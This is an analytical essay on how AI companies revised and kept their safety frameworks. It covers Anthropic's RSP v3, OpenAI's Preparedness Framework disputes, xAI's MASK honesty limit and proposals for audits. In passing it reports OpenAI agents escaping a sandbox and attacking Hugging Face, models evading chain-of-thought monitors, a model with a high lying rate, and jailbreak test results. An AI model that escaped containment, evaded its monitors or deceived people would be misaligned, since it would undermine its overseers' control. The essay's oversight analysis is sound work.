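In February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI, the company had promised the public not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards made the risk acceptable. The promise required Anthropic to wait if it learned how to build such a model before it learned how to protect people from it.

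Version 3.0 contains no such general rule. It sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. The table draws mainly on a comparison that Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote for GovAI, in which they give their own views, not GovAI's.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a dangerous model | Anthropic pauses development or deployment | No general promise to pause |
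| Security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI that automates AI research | A model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Written case for safety at that threshold | Anthropic promises one | Recommended for the whole industry |
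| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, so the promises it weakened were about future models.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression it had bound itself to pause, but he thinks a promise to pause alone was never a good idea.

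One of Karnofsky's reasons is that nobody can tell clearly when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after research that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects AI companies to face this kind of uncertainty for a long time. He argues that a company that paused during it would probably appear to be raising a false alarm.

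Karnofsky also thinks the old policy required safeguards that no company could build in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect a model from government hackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

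In the policy itself, Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a careful company that paused would fall behind careless competitors. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky argues that the old promise threatened the honesty of Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop work, so its staff were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can describe a serious danger in a risk report without automatically having to stop work.

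A developer that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Removing the pause isn't the only way to solve this problem. A firm that must repay its loans early if its profits fall has a similar reason to exaggerate its profits, so lenders insist on an outside auditor. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let someone independent decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the concern about honesty, though not the one about competitors.

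### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's old commitment to pause always had an exception, which became broader over time. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy allowed this if another developer had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to act.

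Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong protections, which it could lower if its competitors were careless. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker protections and promises to strengthen them in certain situations. The first two promises below concern models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
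| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if it has to |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

In the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi points out that the most likely situation is missing, in which Anthropic is level with a strong competitor whose safeguards are worse. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead if it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better.

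The second promise is also fragile, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The third promise is more useful, since it doesn't depend on everyone behaving well. Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy it, so that one company's improvement would push the rest to improve.

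Anthropic now requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if it goes ahead with a model largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks. When it relies on this argument and industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Readers could at least see that Anthropic was using the argument.

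### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so revising it broke no rule. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. thezvi replies in the first of his two posts that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that Anthropic had let them do so.

There is evidence that Anthropic staff described the company's promise to pause as firm. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a critic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if it later wanted to change course. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI governance, said Anthropic had used its promises to recruit people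 who cared about safety, dismiss its critics and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He said the policy had played some role in recruitment and that Anthropic and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this reflected "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and included himself among those who had acted poorly. But he disputed that the policy had weakened the case for regulation, because he thought it was meant to show that such rules could work so that governments would adopt them.

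Thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its promise later, and he doesn't argue that the company should have kept a bad promise merely because it had made it. But he now treats its remaining "commitments" as statements of intent. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to support it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third choice, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

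They still see a drawback, because a company that stopped work would have shown the world that it took the danger seriously, and governments might have acted. A risk report in which a company calls the danger unacceptable but defends a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

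Anthropic was right to admit that it might not pause, but people now have less reason to believe its next promise. Similarly, a builder who discovers that he can't finish a house on time should tell the buyer at once, but she may still be angry if he won the contract by promising the date. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could keep more easily, such as having a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or getting board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability.

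### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, is the newest of the nine versions METR lists. Some revisions strengthened the policy. In early April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even when its promises about competitors didn't require it. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

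The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to settle. Under the February definition, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July threshold is met if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible and substantial cause.

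"Double" here means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled only if a single year brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one.

The July revision also settled how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If AI tools would double the pace of progress but a chip shortage halves it, overall progress stays the same, so Anthropic wouldn't count this threshold as crossed. It reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out. A critic could answer that progress would double as soon as the shortage ended, and that a company would want its safeguards ready by then.

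Readers can debate the change because Anthropic explained it and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The details may matter soon, because the earlier pace Anthropic uses for comparison determines whether the twofold speedup that METR found at the company in November counts as doubling.

Anthropic explained its May change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons much less well. The February version covered models that could significantly help a team of experts cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. The May version covers catastrophes comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that the revision would "better track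 the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this whether more or fewer models would cross the threshold.

### OpenAI's rewrites

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion among the dangers OpenAI would track. OpenAI dropped persuasion when it revised the framework in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. Those measures may catch someone who uses ChatGPT for a propaganda campaign, but they apply after release, whereas a threshold in the framework could have prevented the release of a highly persuasive model. Harmful manipulation returned in OpenAI's compliance framework in May 2026, though without thresholds.

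OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the existing version, which largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the changes to its safety practices weren't solely a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

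OpenAI changed its practices before it revised its framework. Constantin reports that a new monitoring system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. It then made the system compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

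Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the old framework to judge its new model, Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first from OpenAI to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 18 November OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release, but the rewritten framework doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The public has therefore had to judge OpenAI for more than three months by a document that the company says no longer fits its models.

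### What a fair change requires

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments from one version to the next without giving clear reasons. To change its framework fairly, a company should follow five rules:

- It records every change that affects what it has to do, with the old wording beside the new.
- It gives a reason for each of these changes.
- It announces them early enough for staff and outsiders to object.
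- It needs the approval of someone who isn't responsible for releasing its models.
- It doesn't loosen a rule while it is making a decision that the rule governs.

SB 53 covers the second rule and some of the first. A large developer that makes a material change to its compliance framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. But the developer could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model the next day and publish the justification on 31 March. The law also doesn't require a good justification, and it doesn't apply to changes that affect only a voluntary framework, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause.

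Anthropic's own rules are stricter about timing. It promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. The changelog goes back to 2023 and gives reasons for many changes, but it leaves some out. The entry for the second version describes eleven notable changes but not the wider exception for careless competitors, which foreshadowed the end of the pause. Readers would have had to compare the two texts to discover it.

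The 2026 rewrite has a similar gap. Anthropic defended the end of the pause at length, but Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for removing nuclear and radiological weapons from it. They guess that Anthropic no longer thinks these risks are likely to lead to a catastrophe, but Anthropic could have explained the change in one sentence.

Staff had far more notice of the rewrite than the public. Thomas says many employees could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Outsiders saw the policy on the day it took effect. Someone who joined Anthropic in late 2025 because of its commitment to pause might have chosen differently if she had known the company was planning to drop it.

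Anthropic's approval process gives the most influence to the people the policy is supposed to restrain. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and they also decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. The board has to approve any change to the policy, but it only has to consult the Trust. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto over changes that loosen a promise, like the one the Trust already has over the choice of outside reviewers.

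The timing of some changes also invites suspicion. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard for more dangerous models didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, and it put that standard into effect the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get around its safeguards with a jailbreak. A year later, it changed its threshold for new biological weapons two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic would be easier to believe if it applied looser rules only to models it hadn't yet begun to assess, though stricter rules could apply at once.

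OpenAI did better on this point in 2026 by judging Astra against the existing threshold even though it was rewriting the framework. It also announced that a change was coming, but that is of limited use because nobody can object to wording they haven't seen. OpenAI could publish a draft and explain what it plans to remove as well as add. If the new version changes the thresholds for biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI will probably have to revise its compliance framework too, because both documents currently use the same thresholds. Under California law, it would then have 30 days to justify the change.

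## Judging compliance from published documents

An outsider who wants to know whether a company has kept a promise usually has to start with what the company has published. The check has five steps:

1. Find the commitment, in the version that was in force at the time.
2. Find its trigger, the condition under which the company has to act.
3. Establish whether events met that condition.
4. Look for evidence that the company did what it had promised.
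5. If the wording is doubtful, find out who decides what it means.

OpenAI passes one such check on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards when a major release is beyond a High threshold. It treated this model as High for both biology and cybersecurity, and described the safeguards, including some unflattering test results, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In 1,375 hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six harmful requests in a test set. Britain's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of harmful requests that OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries at each.

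It is much harder to check whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk, as the framework requires. OpenAI decided that they had, partly because it expected jailbreaks to be hard to find and thought its monitoring could still catch people who used them. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". An outsider can therefore confirm that OpenAI disclosed its safeguards, but not that the safeguards met the framework's standard.

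### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

Days after the release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53. The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging its work. The Midas Project argued that a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to require them. OpenAI argued that they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

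The relevant text is spread over two of the framework's tables.

| Part of the framework | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| Associated risk | Cyberattacks could increase. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
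| Required safeguards | These include High-standard safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | A possible response is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category |

OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High for cybersecurity but couldn't rule it out, and it wrote that the rating activated the associated safeguards. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use couldn't prevent harm in the way a safeguards report for internal deployment would require. The two sides therefore agreed on most of the facts but disputed what the framework required.

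OpenAI noted in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models with long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson saying the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

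The critics' reading fits the text better, because the list of required safeguards has its own conditions, such as "large-scale internal deployment", and long-range autonomy isn't one of them. OpenAI's reading does fit the purpose of the rule, since safeguards against misalignment address the second risk in the table, which OpenAI linked to autonomy. The separate entry doesn't clearly support either side. A literal reading of it would require a misalignment report for every High model, including those rated High only for biology, but OpenAI lists it as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

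Even on OpenAI's reading, it remains unclear whether the model had long-range autonomy. The spokesperson said that proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated it had none. But OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust test for it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, an American government institute also saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That falls short of a complete attack without human direction, but it is a reason for caution. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out such a capability, yet for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as sufficient reason to omit the safeguards.

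The fifth step is the least satisfactory. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but the framework names nobody to decide what a safeguard rule means. OpenAI decided that alone, in a document published with the model. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clear. Readers could reasonably interpret safety frameworks the same way, and a company that wanted a narrower rule would then have to write it into the framework before the rule was needed.

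California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it doesn't seem to have published one yet. The disputed safeguards matter because other OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox in July.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its compliance framework, which describes risk tiers from 1 to 3, in May. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

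OpenAI writes in its framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is weaker than the commitment Forlini's article describes, which is to assign every new model a tier in each of the framework's four risk categories. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. It writes that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. Those details could include the model's tier, but OpenAI doesn't plainly promise to publish it.

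OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It had published results for GPT-5.6 and Astra under that framework.

For cyberattacks, this answer gives readers most of what they need. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and its definition of Critical is almost identical to the definition of Tier 3, so readers can translate one into the other. They can't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework tracks only one part of that danger, AI that improves itself.

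Outsiders can't determine Astra's tier for loss of control from what OpenAI has published. A Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to a human expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class "could evade" these monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic settings. That is reassuring about Astra's tendencies, but the tier depends on its capabilities. OpenAI hasn't published its view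 on whether Astra's evasion was reliable enough for Tier 2.

The claim that OpenAI broke its own framework is weaker here than in the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project would do better to rely on SB 53, which requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. Those assessments can include the risk of losing control of a model. A court might then have to decide whether alignment results in a system card count as such a summary.

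### xAI's limit on lying

xAI gave its critics a number to check. In August 2025, it published a framework under which it can't deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. That is how the Midas Project describes the rule in Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a score of 71.9%.

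xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own. Her point is a good reason for including coding models in the rule, but it doesn't show that xAI had included them. If the rule covered every model, xAI exceeded its limit by almost 22 percentage points. If it covered only general-purpose chatbots, Grok Code Fast 1 never triggered it. The dispute is therefore about the rule's scope, since xAI's reported answer doesn't challenge the score.

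Both the rule and the figures here come from the accuser, so they are worth checking against xAI's framework and model cards. For example, Gallagher gives a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, an "honesty rate of 49%" and places it just below the threshold. Read literally, that means the model could lie up to 51% of the time, which would breach the 50% limit. She presumably means that it lies 49% of the time, since she counts it as having passed.

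Even an accurately reported score of 49% would be only just under the 50% limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points either way, so the model's real rate could be above the limit. xAI could address this by promising to stay several points below 50%.

### Disputes about what happened

In other cases the rule is fairly clear, but outsiders lack the facts to judge compliance. Gallagher reports that Google's framework commits the company to evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

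The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model since the update, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

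She may be right, but the scores don't prove it, because part of the gain could come from the mode rather than a new underlying model. Google could settle this by saying which model it used and when it ran its tests.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute after its models hacked into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that several safety experts argued the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. One break-in shows that a model can be dangerous, but not necessarily that it meets either criterion. OpenAI had the test results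 and logs that could have shown whether its models did.

When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September, outsiders could check another sentence in the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It hadn't done so. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but it had planned to have better rules by then.

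Each dispute would need different evidence to settle it.

| Dispute | What it turns on | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Wording, then a fact | A ruling on whether the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy and, if they do, a reliable test for it |
| OpenAI's missing tiers | Wording | A ruling on whether "details of these assessments" include the tier |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Wording | The exact scope of xAI's limit |
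| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Facts | The name of the underlying model and dated test records |
| OpenAI's models in July | Mostly facts | Test results for the models that attacked Hugging Face |

### What silence can hide

A company can keep a promise without publishing evidence that it did. Google may have tested Deep Think as its framework required, since the commitment Gallagher quotes is to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. OpenAI may have assigned Astra a tier for loss of control and kept it internal. An outsider who treats every missing disclosure as a breach will sometimes accuse a company wrongly.

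The absence of published problems does not show that a developer has none. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a new process for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning things its models had done in the previous six months. Anyone judging OpenAI from its published documents in August would not have had those reports. The new process may shorten such delays, but OpenAI still has to notice the behaviour and decide that it is worth reporting.

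Outsiders can also question companies directly. Google gave its second answer about Deep Think only because the Midas Project followed up on the first, and the Future of Life Institute surveys companies for its AI Safety Index. The replies are only the companies' own claims, but they are on record, so a later investigator can compare them with what happened.

Relying on published documents also penalises candid companies. The Midas Project could build its case about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had admitted that its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report and that it had no robust test for autonomy. If OpenAI had left out both admissions, its critics would have had much less evidence and the model would have been no safer. Watchdogs should therefore credit a company for disclosing a problem, even as they report the breach.

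Gallagher sorts the Midas Project's cases into companies that evade, ignore or change their rules, and finds that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. These cases are serious, but the record also can't be used to measure how often companies keep their commitments, because a watchdog investigates releases where something looks wrong. Measuring that would require checking every commitment that applied to a sample of releases, including those where nothing looked wrong.

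The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave can't fill this gap, because they cover only what companies promised.

### Why vague promises are safer

Outside scrutiny makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, as SB 53's penalties do. Suppose two developers each make ten promises. The first makes all ten precise and keeps nine. The second makes one precise promise, which it keeps, and adds "as appropriate" to the other nine. A watchdog can show that the first developer broke a promise but not that the second did, even though the public can confirm nine kept promises from the first and only one from the second.

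Companies have a reason to prefer vague commitments to specific ones. If xAI had promised to deploy only models with "an acceptable level of honesty", nobody could have used a score of 71.9% against it. Gallagher believes Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that the company follows it. However, she can't know Anthropic's motives.

Public comparisons of frameworks put some pressure on developers to be more specific, and vague wording doesn't fully protect them in court. California's suit against OpenAI relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But neither the comparisons nor the legal risk does much to help a reader tell whether a particular model met a particular standard.

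### Making precision less costly

One remedy is for someone other than the developer to decide what a framework must contain. Gallagher compares this with accounting in the United States, where a nonprofit board with technical expertise writes the standards that public companies are audited against, and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would define the results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

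Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of such standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best ones. Gallagher partly agrees, and would leave the technical detail to experts who don't work for the companies. A regulator could accept Ball's argument and still require xAI to state a limit, the models it covers and the margin for error, without choosing the limit itself. Ziosi and her co-authors say that one choice California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice is how detailed frameworks should be, so the state may not need a new law to ask for more detail.

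Regulators could also be more lenient towards a company that sets itself a strict rule, fails to meet it and promptly says so. Listed British companies already have a similar arrangement, "comply or explain", which lets them depart from parts of the corporate governance code if they explain why. An AI company could abuse this by explaining away every inconvenient rule. It would therefore need to explain each departure before releasing the model, when others could still object, and publish a count of its departures.

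The easiest improvement would be to publish a compliance sheet with every release. For each commitment, the company would state whether the model had triggered it, what the company had done and where readers could find the evidence. It would have to write "withheld" or "not done" where it now writes nothing. It would also have to decide how to interpret any ambiguous wording before the release, and publicly commit to that interpretation. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one row would have shown that the model was High for cybersecurity, that OpenAI had not met its standard for safeguards against misalignment in internal use, and that it considered those safeguards unnecessary because it had found no evidence of long-range autonomy. OpenAI disclosed all of this in February, but readers had to piece it together from a long system card and two tables in another document.

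## Reviewers, auditors and courts

Published documents can't settle a dispute if the deciding evidence is in a company's internal records. Suppose a developer promises to monitor its AI agents, and a rumour spreads that the monitor was off for three weeks. An external reviewer could judge whether the company's conclusions about risk still hold, and an auditor could check whether it broke its promise. In most places, the company can refuse both of them, but it can't refuse a court that orders it to hand over the logs.

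### Who reviews Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic promises that at least one outsider who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" will review its risk reports on models that can automate AI research. It only "aims" to get outside review for risk reports in general.

Anthropic selects the reviewer, but since 29 April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice and to request a review. Anthropic has also had to brief the Trust regularly since then. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so they have little reason to accept a reviewer who is too friendly to it.

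A reviewer who depended on Anthropic's fees would also have a reason to be lenient, because Anthropic could hire someone else next time. METR avoids part of this problem by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. It still needs the companies' goodwill to get access.

Once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must arrange a full review of its report on the model only if the report is heavily redacted. Readers can check for themselves whether a lightly redacted report's argument is consistent, but not whether Anthropic's records support it. If a report claimed that a monitor covered 99% of agents' activity, for example, readers would have to take the figure on trust. It would be better to require a full review whenever a model crosses the threshold, however little Anthropic redacts.

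### What METR's reviews added

Anthropic tried external review before the policy included it. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models carrying out sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR read the unredacted report and published a review. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed with parts of the argument.

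Such a disagreement matters for the next model even if it makes no difference to the current one. The argument that a model isn't capable enough to sabotage anything stops applying when a more capable model arrives, while the argument that the company would catch sabotage holds as long as the monitoring works. A reader who learns only that METR agreed with the conclusion can't tell which argument METR found convincing.

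Reviewers with access to redacted material can influence the public version of a report, unlike readers who see only the finished document. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of the February 2026 report, it read the redacted passages and questioned Anthropic, and then expected the company to revise the public version.

Both reviews depended on what Anthropic chose to show. METR could ask for a missing document only if it knew or suspected that the document existed.

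### Checking whether a company kept its promises

A compliance review tests whether a company did what its framework requires. Anthropic showed what one can find when it reviewed the first year of its own policy in 2024. Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update.
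- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- It hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin in the policy, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four shortcomings had posed minimal risk. That is probably true of the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a dangerous ability could have gone undetected without them. Anthropic had recorded this limitation in an internal report that outsiders couldn't see.

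Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a list of its breaches of its own safety policy, but it also judged for itself how serious they were and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. An independent reviewer might have agreed with its assessment of the late tests but disputed its assessment of the weak tests.

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent outsider check whether a company follows its safety framework. They expect these reviews to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect the reviews to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation, though they think practices from other industries could limit these problems.

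Under their design, a company decides who conducts the review, what information the reviewer can use, how to assess compliance, what to tell the public, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each decision, they set out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options.

A company could therefore announce a compliance review that was independent in name but gave the reviewer access to very little. In Anthropic's 2024 case, a reviewer could have found the three-day delay from a list of test dates, but would have needed the test set-ups, or candid interviews with the people who ran the tests, to find the missing techniques. Timing also matters, because a review held a year later can embarrass a company but can't stop it from releasing a model it tested badly.

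Even a reviewer with full access can't tell whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk without deciding what the phrase means. She should therefore have to publish how she interpreted each unclear rule. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but they will cover only compliance, not how strict a framework is.

### How much confidence an audit can support

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

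If a developer's monitor was off for three weeks, an auditor who visited in a different month could truthfully report that the monitor worked. An auditor with continuous access to the logs would notice the gap, as long as nobody could alter the logs. The central logs that Anthropic plans to keep would be a good place for an auditor to look.

The levels are useful because "independently audited" could describe either auditor's work. A customer who knew the level could tell how much to trust the claim.

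An auditor can have good access and still lack independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies could examine the mortgage securities they rated, but the banks that sold the securities chose and paid them. Many securities with the highest rating turned out to be worth very little. AI companies could avoid a similar arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

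### Evaluators inside the company

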